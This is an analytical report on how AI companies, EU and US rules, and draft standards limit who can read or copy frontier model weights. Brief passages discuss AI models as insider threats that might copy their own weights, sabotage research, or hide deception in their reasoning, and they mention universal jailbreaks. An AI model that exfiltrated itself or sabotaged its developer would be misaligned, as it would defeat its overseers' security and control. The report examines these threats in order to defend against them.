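In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to protect unreleased model weights by investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats. In the longer version of the text, they agreed to give access to the weights only to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment.

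The companies promised to limit which people and, more loosely, which systems could access the weights. A company at RAND's SL2 could easily keep this promise while still letting a researcher who needed the weights for her job copy them to another server. The companies made the promise before RAND's report existed, so they were almost certainly not avoiding its advice.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies repeated the pledge on cybersecurity and insider threats in almost the same words, again without mentioning interfaces. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess and respond to severe risks. Four more companies joined later. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and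 that all of them except the Korean company Naver included measures to protect weights. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework.

### The promises side by side

The table below sorts the promises of eight companies. For every company except Anthropic, the quotations come from the extracts in METR's comparison. A dash means that the extracts contain no such promise, though the company's full document may contain one. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

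Anthropic has three rows because its promises have changed so much. The first covers its non-binding plans of October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates. The second covers version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the third covers version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| Company and document | Outcome | People | Copies and systems | Narrow interface | Output |
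|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, plans of October 2024 (non-binding) | – | "Grant temporary access" | – | Tooling "without direct access to model weights" | – |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (since replaced) | "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" | "weight access minimization" (expected) | Storage on "only approved, restricted systems" | – | – |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | – | – | – | – |
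| OpenAI, version 2 | – | "Access Management" | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Security levels "in line with the RAND framework" | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | "prevent hacking or exfiltration" | "core research team" (High risk); "a small number of experts" (Critical) | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" (High) | "core research", safety and security teams (High) | Encrypted weights (High); "high-trust developer environments" (Critical, "likely") | – | "physical bandwidth limitations" (Critical, "likely") |
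| Amazon | "prevent unauthorized access to model weights" | "Critical Permission Groups" | Isolated networks; local copies "fully encrypted" | – | – |
| xAI | No theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | – | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA | – | "essential personnel" | – | – | – |

Anthropic has the only entry in the interface column, and it called the plan behind that entry non-binding. In October 2024 the company said it would give its researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights", which sounds much like RAND's reviewed functions. It also planned to replace permanent, highly privileged access to weights with temporary access. To get it, staff would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware security device, give a reason and obtain another employee's approval. Anthropic said that many of the measures in the plan were already in place, but did not say which ones.

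Microsoft comes closest to promising an output limit. It says that suitable security requirements for models that pose a critical risk "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, but that security practices for such models need further work. For models one risk level below, it relies mainly on encryption, several layers of defence, simulated attacks and limits on who has access.

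Most of the limits on who can access weights are conditional. Meta would restrict a model to a small number of experts only once it reached the company's Critical threshold. At the High threshold, a core research team keeps its access. Meta also says it will stop developing a model at the Critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk, so the tightest limit may apply to a model that few people need to work on. For Critical models, Meta promises protection against theft only as far as it is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", and a company that found narrow interfaces too slow could rely on the second condition. NVIDIA promises to restrict weights to essential personnel "initially", before deployment.

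Amazon gives more detail than most, though it describes its current practice and doesn't promise anything new. It says engineers must belong to the right permission group and have a hardware token to work with model data, and that it encrypts any local, temporary copies used for experiments and testing. If "model data" includes weights, as seems likely, its researchers may make the sort of copy that RAND allows at SL2 and forbids at SL3. Encryption protects such a copy from someone who steals the disk, but not from the researcher, who has to decrypt it to use it. Amazon also says that its machines have confidential-computing properties, which RAND doesn't require until SL4, so it could be ahead of RAND's list in one respect and behind it in another.

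xAI says that it "has implemented" security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. This too is a company's account of itself, and a very broad one if we take it literally, because a disgruntled employee is a motivated non-state actor. I doubt that xAI meant to claim that no employee could take the weights. It also describes measures against large-scale extraction of its models' reasoning text, but these are a defence against imitation and say nothing about copying the weights.

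OpenAI requires six kinds of security practice for models at its High threshold, under headings such as "Access Management" and "Defense in Depth". A narrow interface would fit under either heading, but so would much simpler measures, such as good password management. For models at the Critical threshold, OpenAI promised security controls during development, whether or not it planned to release the model, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

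### Borrowing RAND's levels

Google DeepMind relies on RAND's scale more than the other seven companies do. It recommends level 2 for models that could significantly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or harmful manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for models that could replace whole teams of its AI researchers.

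RAND first calls for narrow interfaces at SL3. Under these recommendations, Google would need one for a model that sped up AI research but not for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. One argument for this ranking is that a rival could use a stolen research model to build other dangerous models, though a thief could do harm sooner with a model that helps build weapons.

Google refers to RAND's levels but does not adopt its lists of controls. It describes the levels as goals or principles and expects the concrete measures to change substantially. So Google would not be committed to any of RAND's three kinds of interface, even for a model at level 3. For level 4, Google adds that the whole field must adopt the recommendation, so it is not really a promise by Google.

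Two smaller developers, Magic and G42, have made different security commitments. Magic, which builds coding models, says it will base its security measures on RAND's report once its models become proficient in dangerous areas. It mentions strong access controls on parameters (another word for weights) but no interface. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has its own four levels. At its level 2, theft should already be "highly unlikely" even for state-sponsored attackers, whereas RAND doesn't expect a company to stop such attackers before SL4. A company's level number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale it uses. G42 also describes its levels 3 and 4 in such similar words that they are hard to tell apart.

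### A framework without a company

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025, last updated August 13) mentions interfaces, encryption of weights and limits on internal access, but it is a template rather than any company's commitment. METR wrote it from the perspective of a "hypothetical frontier AI developer" and left gaps for a real one to fill in. It is in the first person plural, so a reader could easily mistake it for a company's promise.

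The imaginary company tracks every copy of its weights across all devices and locations, prevents staff from copying them to unmanaged devices, and limits "unmonitored internal access". It also prevents "unnecessary interface-access", so people who don't need a model can't use it even through a narrow interface. The clearest rule applies to AI systems, which at higher levels of risk may use other models only through inference, "with no direct weight access". METR includes no such outright ban for human researchers.

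METR warns that the template isn't necessarily its idea of a good framework and that the measures may not be enough. The template covers three of the four kinds of limit in about a page, leaving out only a cap on output. METR has put the text in the public domain, so a company could copy these promises into its own policy.

### Which insiders did ASL-3 cover?

In 2025, Anthropic changed its policy's promise about the people whom a narrow interface is supposed to constrain. The policy then used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections for models of increasing capability. Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

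In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the standard to focus on results and removed much of the detail about particular safeguards. The company now aimed to be highly protected against most attempts to steal weights. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an unofficial copy in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists the attackers this version covered, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and "internal employees". The standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

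On May 14, 2025, Anthropic released version 2.2. The list in the main text was unchanged and still included internal employees, but a footnote now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means employees working for a capable government.

Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. A basic insider has neither, however skilled at hacking. A new researcher who can open a checkpoint therefore counts as sophisticated even if she knows nothing about hacking. Anthropic put sophisticated insiders out of scope, including our researcher at her own machine.

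From May 2025, the ASL-3 commitment covered fewer insider threats than RAND's SL3, although both were aimed at roughly the same outside attackers.

Moving staff from permanent to temporary access, as Anthropic had planned in 2024, would not have brought them back under its promise to protect the weights from basic insiders, because the footnote also counts anyone who can request access as a sophisticated insider. A narrow interface might have, since a researcher who can use a model only through reviewed functions, and can no longer request access to the underlying machines, is arguably a basic insider. The wording leaves some doubt because those functions run on a system that processes weights. But if sending prompts to that system counted as access, nearly every employee would be a sophisticated insider, which can't be what Anthropic intended. The footnote also doesn't specify whether an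 insider must be an Anthropic employee, which later caused a dispute about staff at cloud companies.

The exclusion did not extend to criminal hackers, who may well get in by taking over a researcher's account. Although the standard did not require Anthropic to stop the researcher herself from copying the weights, Anthropic had to be highly protected against a criminal who had stolen her password. It could try to keep the account safe, or it could use a narrow interface to limit what a thief could do with the account. Anthropic also still expected "weight access minimization" to be among its measures.

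### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave two arguments for the change in its changelog, one for each kind of model. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that reliably gets around a model's refusals, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so these employees did not affect the risk much.

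The comparison with jailbreaks may well be right, but a company can often block a jailbreak once it learns of it, and nobody can recall a stolen file. Having few potential thieves is also limited reassurance, because one is enough, as in the Miqu leak. How much risk a small group adds depends on how far the company can trust each member, as in Nevo's calculation. Anthropic gave neither the number of employees in the group nor an estimate like Nevo's.

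Anthropic argued that the main danger from models that can automate junior research is an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't generally depend on anyone stealing weights. This view is reasonable, but it leaves unclear why Anthropic continued to require ASL-3 security, a standard against theft, for these models.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 eight days after the change, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The earlier, broader promise about insiders therefore never applied to a released model.

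### What version 3 did with the standard

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. The company no longer defines ASL-3 as a standard that lists which attackers are in and out of scope. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls", but says the specifics may change. Anthropic removed the footnote about insiders without replacing it, so the promise presumably still rests on protections designed with those insiders out of scope.

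Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 when a model required it, the company might temporarily store the weights in a single-purpose isolated network, which resembles RAND's third kind of interface. Anthropic also promised in that case to pause training of comparable or more capable models and, as a last resort, to delete the weights. In version 3, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

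Anthropic's stronger security measures are mostly in the second part. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to create novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry. For its own models of this kind, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. Google likewise treats security at level 4 as a task for the whole industry.

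Anthropic addresses insiders again at its highest threshold, which covers models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It recommends that developers of such models be able to show that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access would not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. It wants controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. This goes well beyond the old ASL-3 and, for insiders, seems closer to what RAND had in mind, but it too is a recommendation for the industry.

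At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans "moonshot" research into unusually strong security. The logs would help the company discover that our researcher had copied a checkpoint, but the copying might take only half an hour, so they would help in time only if somebody read the alert quickly.

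Anthropic sets more detailed goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals on which it will grade itself, and "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it reported that it had launched the moonshot projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work itself. It has also said it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is falling short.

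Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model at the highest threshold. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safety measure that a competitor adopts, if it could do so at similar cost. A rival might trigger this second promise by showing that its researchers work productively through narrow interfaces, but it would have to provide strong evidence, and companies rarely publish much about their internal security.

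### Checking an outcome and checking a control

Most of these promises concern outcomes, namely that certain attackers will not be able to steal the weights. A promise to follow RAND's interface rule instead commits a developer to installing a particular control. An inspector can check that control by asking for the list of accounts that can read the weights, logging in as an ordinary researcher and trying to copy a checkpoint. After what may be a few days, the inspector can give a fairly definite answer.

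A promised outcome is much harder to check. To test whether a company could stop the criminal groups in RAND's SL3, an inspector would have to give about ten experienced professionals several months and a million dollars to try to steal the weights. Even if they failed, another team might have succeeded. The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence of security, since perhaps nobody has tried, or somebody has succeeded without the company noticing.

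In version 2.2, Anthropic also excludes some attackers from the ASL-3 standard. If testers posing as a researcher used her account to extract the whole model, they would have found a serious weakness, but they would not have shown that Anthropic had failed to meet the standard.

A company can install a control exactly as promised and gain little security from it. For example, its security team might approve a function that accepts any loss function. Nobody would have direct read access to the weights, so an inspector would be satisfied, but the weights could still leak. A fixed list of controls can also go out of date. Anthropic gives a similar reason for abandoning, at future levels, lists which it found "overly rigid", and RAND expected its own lists to need correction.

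Promises about outcomes and promises about controls work better together, because the outcome explains what the control is for and somebody can inspect the control. RAND pairs them at every level, but companies that borrow its levels can easily drop one or the other. Even METR asks for the SL3 "security goal" when a model is dangerous in cyberattacks and for SL3 "standards" when it is dangerous in biology. The difference may be accidental, but on a strict reading only the standards would oblige a company to move the researcher in our example off her own machine.

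Anthropic has made one promise that falls between the two. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and it has promised to either maintain the safeguards they describe or report noteworthy departures. If a report described a narrow interface, Anthropic could later remove the interface but would have to say so. Outsiders have limited means of checking. The policy provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures, but "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published its reports on time without finding out whether a researcher can copy the weights.

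## What do laws, codes and later standards ask for?

The European Union has come closest to requiring narrow interfaces by law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect each model, and the infrastructure it runs on, from cyberattacks. The Act doesn't list the controls they should use, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the code, which the EU published on July 10, 2025, and some of the listed controls deal specifically with interfaces to weights.

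### A voluntary code under a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Its main benefit is a clearer idea of what the European Commission, the EU's executive, will look for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

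The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Code has three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show the Commission by other means that it complies.

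Weights come under Commitment 6 of the safety and security chapter, which Zacherl reproduces in *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition. Like RAND, the Code combines an outcome with a list of controls. A signatory first sets a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. The signatory then adopts the controls in an appendix, phasing them in as its models become more capable. It may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

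### The Code's controls beside RAND's SL3

The Code calls weights "parameters" and uses "hardened" for what RAND would call a narrow interface. Its controls protect weights the developer has not published, including the weights of models it sells through an API.

| Subject | EU Code | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | A registry of every device and location that stores weights, and alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | A few centrally managed copies; several people approve each new one |
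| Access | Only people and software that need it, with multi-factor login and a check at least every six months | Up to 100 people on the limited-output machine, 50 in the isolated network and 20 able to copy |
| Interface code | Thorough review by a security team, automated review, or both | Functions that the security team finds hard to abuse; two people approve each change |
| Output | "methods such as output rate limiting", with no figure | Example figures, such as 400 KB per hour, for the machine that runs any code |
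| Raw access | A limit on the number of people, with no figure | None outside the isolated network |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, sandboxes around models, and integrity tests of staff | A programme to detect insider threats, and reviews of sensitive actions |
| Confidential computing | "as appropriate" | Not required until SL4 |

The most important difference, in the row on raw access, is that a signatory must limit the number of people who have "non-hardened interface-access", which implies that some people still have it. The researcher in the first example, who keeps a checkpoint on a machine she controls, could be one of them. Her company would have to list the machine in its registry, encrypt the stored weights, run a background check on her and confirm twice a year that she still needs access. She could still copy the checkpoint, which she would have to give up at SL3.

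The company would then have to explain how this arrangement meets a Security Goal that includes insiders. That might be awkward, but the Code doesn't specify which insiders the goal must cover. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which its current promises build on, excluded everyone who already had access to systems that process weights. A Security Goal with the same exclusion might technically pass, since it would still mention insiders. But the AI Office would have good grounds to object, because the Code aims its background checks at people with that access.

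The Code's background checks also cover people whom RAND's limits leave out. They apply to anyone who has, or might reasonably obtain, the ability to read or change unpublished weights or the systems that control access to them. An engineer who edits the interface's code therefore needs a background check even if she never opens a checkpoint. Requiring a second person to approve her edits would be a stronger protection, but the Code doesn't require this.

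The registry is useful, especially for finding forgotten copies, but it doesn't reduce the total number of copies. A company with 200 checkpoints on 200 managed servers would comply as long as it had recorded them all. RAND wants companies to keep only a few central copies because each extra one needs protecting. However, a signatory's obligations cover old checkpoints until it has published the weights or securely deleted them.

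A company can also satisfy the review clause with automated review alone. That review must be at least as strict as the strictest one the company uses for other sensitive code, so a company with lax standards may apply them here too. Automated tools are good at finding known kinds of programming error, but they may not detect that a function which runs any loss function can return the weights, because such a function works as its programmer intended. The clause also doesn't mention functions that are safe individually but reveal weights when combined.

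The Code gives no figure for output, so companies can choose very loose limits. A company could set a limit of 10 GB per day, at which a thief could extract the 4-bit version of the 1 TB model in 25 days. RAND's example of 1 per cent of the weights' size per year would allow 10 GB per *year*. A fixed number would have gone out of date as models changed size, and the right number also depends on how the company uses its servers. But the experts could have instead asked each company to calculate how long a theft would take at its chosen limit.

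The Code goes further than SL3 in two respects. A signatory should use confidential computing where appropriate, and it must treat its own models as possible insider threats that might copy themselves or sabotage the company's work. It must also explicitly authorise the software that can access weights, as well as the people. An AI agent is software, so a company can't give thousands of agents access to a checkpoint just because it has authorised the researcher who started them.

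### Evaluators and the exemption for weaker models

Under the Code, evaluators should receive activations, gradients and logits when their tests require them, with security measures suited to that access. Outside evaluators who might gain access to the weights must also pass background checks.

Signatories may not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. This partly addresses the concern that evaluators reveal their test questions when they work on a developer's machine. It also restricts how the developer can monitor for theft. Counting the bytes an evaluator takes out should be acceptable, because it doesn't require storing or reading the messages, but searching the results for hidden weights would need the evaluator's consent. An output limit therefore suits outside evaluators better than a defence that depends on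 inspecting what they send.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anybody can download. If a rival released a more capable model than the 500-billion-weight one for anyone to download, the researcher's company could let her copy its own model freely without breaking this commitment. This exemption is sensible because a thief would do better to download the rival's model. The most capable downloadable model, whoever made it, therefore sets the level above which the commitment requires companies to protect their weights.

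The Code's exemption for models inferior to a published one is less convincing when the two models have different strengths. A model could be worse than the published one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, and the Code doesn't explain how to decide which is inferior. Weights can also reveal how a company trained them, which may interest a competitor even after the model has fallen behind. A cautious company would compare the models' dangerous capabilities separately before relaxing its controls.

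### What the Commission can find out and enforce

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report that sets out the Security Goal, every security measure, and how far the measures follow relevant guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance. For its most capable models, the signatory normally updates the Model Report at least every six months, and it may redact only what national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary. If signatories are following the Code, the AI Office already has a much better account of who can read frontier weights than anyone has published. Signatories must also report the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident.

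The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2, 2026, and first used its powers later that month. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that it had demanded information from some developers of the "most advanced" models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, August 26). The Commission asked about their cybersecurity and physical protection, in particular how they stop humans or AI from stealing a model, and about how much access they give to outside evaluators. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some developers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

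The AI Office sent the requests on August 24 under the heading "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which include security. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, which must be wrong because Euractiv had reported the requests three days earlier.

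By October 11 the Commission was reviewing replies and had not announced any violation or penalty. Arab 48 says these replies came from more than 30 companies and concerned safety and security, but Euractiv and Mondaq use that number for a separate set of requests about copyright and training data. The number of companies that had to describe their security is therefore not public, and is probably smaller.

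The Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information or keeps failing to reply. It can also evaluate a model itself, ask the developer to take specific measures, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. Developers have longer to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The Commission could find it difficult to insist on a narrow interface. The Act requires adequate protection, so a company that let fifty researchers read the weights could argue that monitoring and background checks were enough. The Commission would then have to show why they weren't. The Code helps the Commission, because a signatory that hardens none of its interfaces must justify its alternative. But the Code gives no figure for raw access that the Commission could hold a company to.

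### Federal guidance in the United States

The US federal government has relied on voluntary guidance. In April 2024 the National Security Agency, together with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It recommends hardening interfaces to model weights to make the weights harder to steal, for example by having an API return only the data a task needs. It also recommends isolating stored weights in a protected vault, a separate restricted zone or a hardware security module.

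The agencies' guidance came out shortly before RAND's final report and gives similar advice, but it was written for organisations that run AI systems somebody else has developed. It therefore suits the customer whose employee leaked Miqu better than it suits a laboratory's researchers, who need far more from a model than the answers an API returns. The agencies set no limits on output or on the number of people with access.

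NIST, the US standards institute, is working on more detailed guidance. Its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, wasn't written with model weights in mind, so in August 2025 NIST proposed a series of AI "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular uses, including a planned one for AI developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found a similar gap in existing data-centre standards. These don't define weights and checkpoints as critical data, so an auditor who follows them could inspect a data centre thoroughly without asking who can copy the model. They also lack a common vocabulary for incidents such as weight exfiltration.

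Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST, examine the computers in AI data centres and propose basic protections. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft recommends giving each user and program as little access as possible, discusses confidential computing, and calls the gateway through which requests reach a model a "critical security chokepoint". Its security measures focus more on data-centre operators than on model owners, and it leaves personnel and buildings to a related project. NIST took comments until September 25, 2026. The guidance is voluntary, but Wiley Rein expects that it may be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications were.

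RAND's levels are also the subject of standards work. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists a RAND talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on a data-centre framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A proper SL3 standard would give companies and inspectors something more precise than the 2024 benchmarks.

### State laws: describing security or adopting a control

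California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer secures unpublished weights against modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law does not require a narrow interface, a cap on output or a limit on the number of people with access. A company could describe a system in which 300 researchers read the weights directly and still meet this requirement.

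The description does have legal force, because the developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially misleading statements about whether it does. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A company that wrote that researchers use its most capable model only through reviewed functions could be penalized for giving some of them a checkpoint, but there would be little to enforce if it had written only that it uses "appropriate access controls". The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to be vague, though it also lets a company make its promises more credible.

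METR (2025) combined the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53 in a November revision of its template for company frameworks, marking which passages come from each. METR reads the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the company will carry out its security commitment. A company can therefore use one document for both regimes, but the AI Office also receives the detailed Model Report, while readers in California see only what the company publishes.

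New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's approach. The Act mainly requires companies to describe their security and then follow that description. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit doesn't oblige a company to adopt a narrow interface either, but it could establish whether one exists if the auditor tests the controls rather than just comparing the company's documents.

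### A standard for the most capable attackers

The most specific text on interfaces is version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's standard, which Thiergart, Tzfati and their co-authors published in March 2026. The Task Force is a non-profit project that began a year earlier and includes engineers from frontier laboratories. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the work is urgent because, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

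The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. The draft centres on Weight Enclaves, which run only approved software and have a hardware cap on outgoing data. Two people would have to approve operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted staff group.

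The cap is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. It depends on the model being much larger than the outputs people need, and the draft calls for other controls where the model is too small. The draft gives no figure for the cap, because the right threshold depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects, whereas RAND's SL5 included a figure of 50 GB a month.

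Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. One is to remove a model's reasoning text inside the enclave and send out only the answer. A connection limited to 400 KB per hour, the figure from RAND's SL3, can carry about 90,000 tokens of plain text each hour. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token answer, that is enough for eight complete responses, or 180 answers without the reasoning. Anyone checking the reasoning for signs of deception would then have to do so inside the enclave. They also suggest that the protected model send out only a high-level research plan, which less capable models outside would carry out.

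Chip makers would have to do much of the work. The draft calls for processors that can keep the rest of the computer from reading their memory, even if an attacker controls that computer. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, this protection still depends partly on the computer's main processor, and the commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so the Task Force wants laboratories to negotiate with suppliers now.

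The draft is a non-binding proposal. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. Their help doesn't mean that either company has adopted the standard.

Several of its open questions concern staff. The authors don't know whether a private company can vet its employees well enough to keep out agents of a powerful state, or whether it would need government clearances to do so. They are also unsure how closely a company may monitor employees under privacy laws in California and Illinois, two states that want developers to take security seriously.

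Data entering the network is another unsolved problem. A laboratory has to bring in training data and software, and either could contain material designed to make a model sabotage research or help steal weights. Everything would stay in a separate staging area for screening, but according to this draft, no existing screening method is reliable against sophisticated attackers. The draft also contains no measures specifically for a model that tries to steal its own weights, though many of the defences against states would help.

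For now, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that a facility meets the physical requirements for SL5, so a laboratory could qualify without any outside inspection. The authors ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

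## What evidence shows that laboratories do this?

Most public evidence about who can read a frontier model's weights comes from the company that owns the model. Anthropic has published a detailed account of its controls, including some of their weaknesses. Its documents give a fair idea of what one laboratory has done since RAND's report, although outsiders can confirm little of it.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

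Outside inspection is the best evidence, because inspectors can test the controls themselves. But they see only the systems the company shows them, on the days they visit, and could easily miss a copy of the weights on a forgotten server.

A company's own account of the controls it already has in place is the next strongest evidence. Its security staff know which controls exist, and in California a large developer risks a penalty for materially misleading statements about whether it follows its own framework. But the company chooses what to describe, so it can truthfully write that a second employee approves all access to weights even if hundreds of people get approval every week. Admissions of weakness are more credible than claims of strength because a company has little reason to invent a weakness.

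Press reports that quote unnamed staff can reveal things a company would rather hide, such as people routinely bypassing a control. But a researcher quoted in one usually knows how her own team works and may not know how many people across the company can open a checkpoint. Readers also can't tell whether she has a grievance or is describing a rule that has since changed.

Ratings of public documents are the weakest evidence on this question. Raters can compare how clear and ambitious companies' policies are, but they learn only what the companies have written about who can read the weights. A company with excellent security may score worse than a poorly secured one because its policy is shorter. If the raters also send out a questionnaire, the replies are still the companies' own accounts.

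### What Anthropic put in place in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it launched Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its announcement mentioned more than 100 security controls, and its longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes a selection of them.

Two-party authorization is the control that most affects researchers. Anthropic planned it in October 2024 and has since reported that it is in place. If the researcher with the date problem worked at Anthropic and needed a checkpoint, a second person would have to approve her request, and her permission would expire automatically after a limited time.

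This improves on permanent access because an intruder who takes over her account must also deceive or compromise a second person, and the security team has fewer open permissions to watch. But Anthropic describes nothing that would prevent her from reading or copying the weights once her colleague has approved the request. At RAND's SL3 she would lose direct read access unless she worked on the isolated network, whereas Anthropic reported only the approval step.

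Anthropic called its output-rate limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the other controls. It said that building them had forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect attacks. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, so they were presumably not that low in May 2025.

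Anthropic gives no figure for its limits, and the right figure depends on how quickly the company would notice a theft. A thief might need only a heavily compressed copy of the 1 TB example model, which would be 62.5 GB. If Anthropic took a week to notice the theft, the limit would have to be below about 100 KB per second. If it noticed within an hour, 17 MB per second would be low enough. RAND's example limit of 400 KB per hour is about 900 times stricter than the one-week limit because it has to work even if nobody notices for years. Anthropic's approach therefore depends much more on its alarms than RAND's does.

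Software allowlisting, another of the new controls, allows only approved programs to run on employees' devices. This makes it harder for an intruder to take over a researcher's laptop and use her access, but it doesn't restrict what she can do on the server that holds the weights.

Anthropic also began requiring additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and Claude helped to review routine changes. Anthropic doesn't specify which changes needed a second human reviewer, so its account doesn't show whether it met RAND's rule that two people approve every change to an interface.

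In the report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, so some people or systems could still avoid some controls. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks, and described the output limits as preparation for that.

None of this shows that Anthropic removed its researchers' access to raw weights. In October 2024 it was planning tooling that would let them work without that access, but the May 2025 report doesn't mention that tooling among the controls in place. The emphasis on two-party authorization suggests that some employees still needed to open the weights.

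### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so copies of the weights are stored in data centres that other companies run. After Anthropic announced the arrangement with Microsoft, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaching its own ASL-3 standard.

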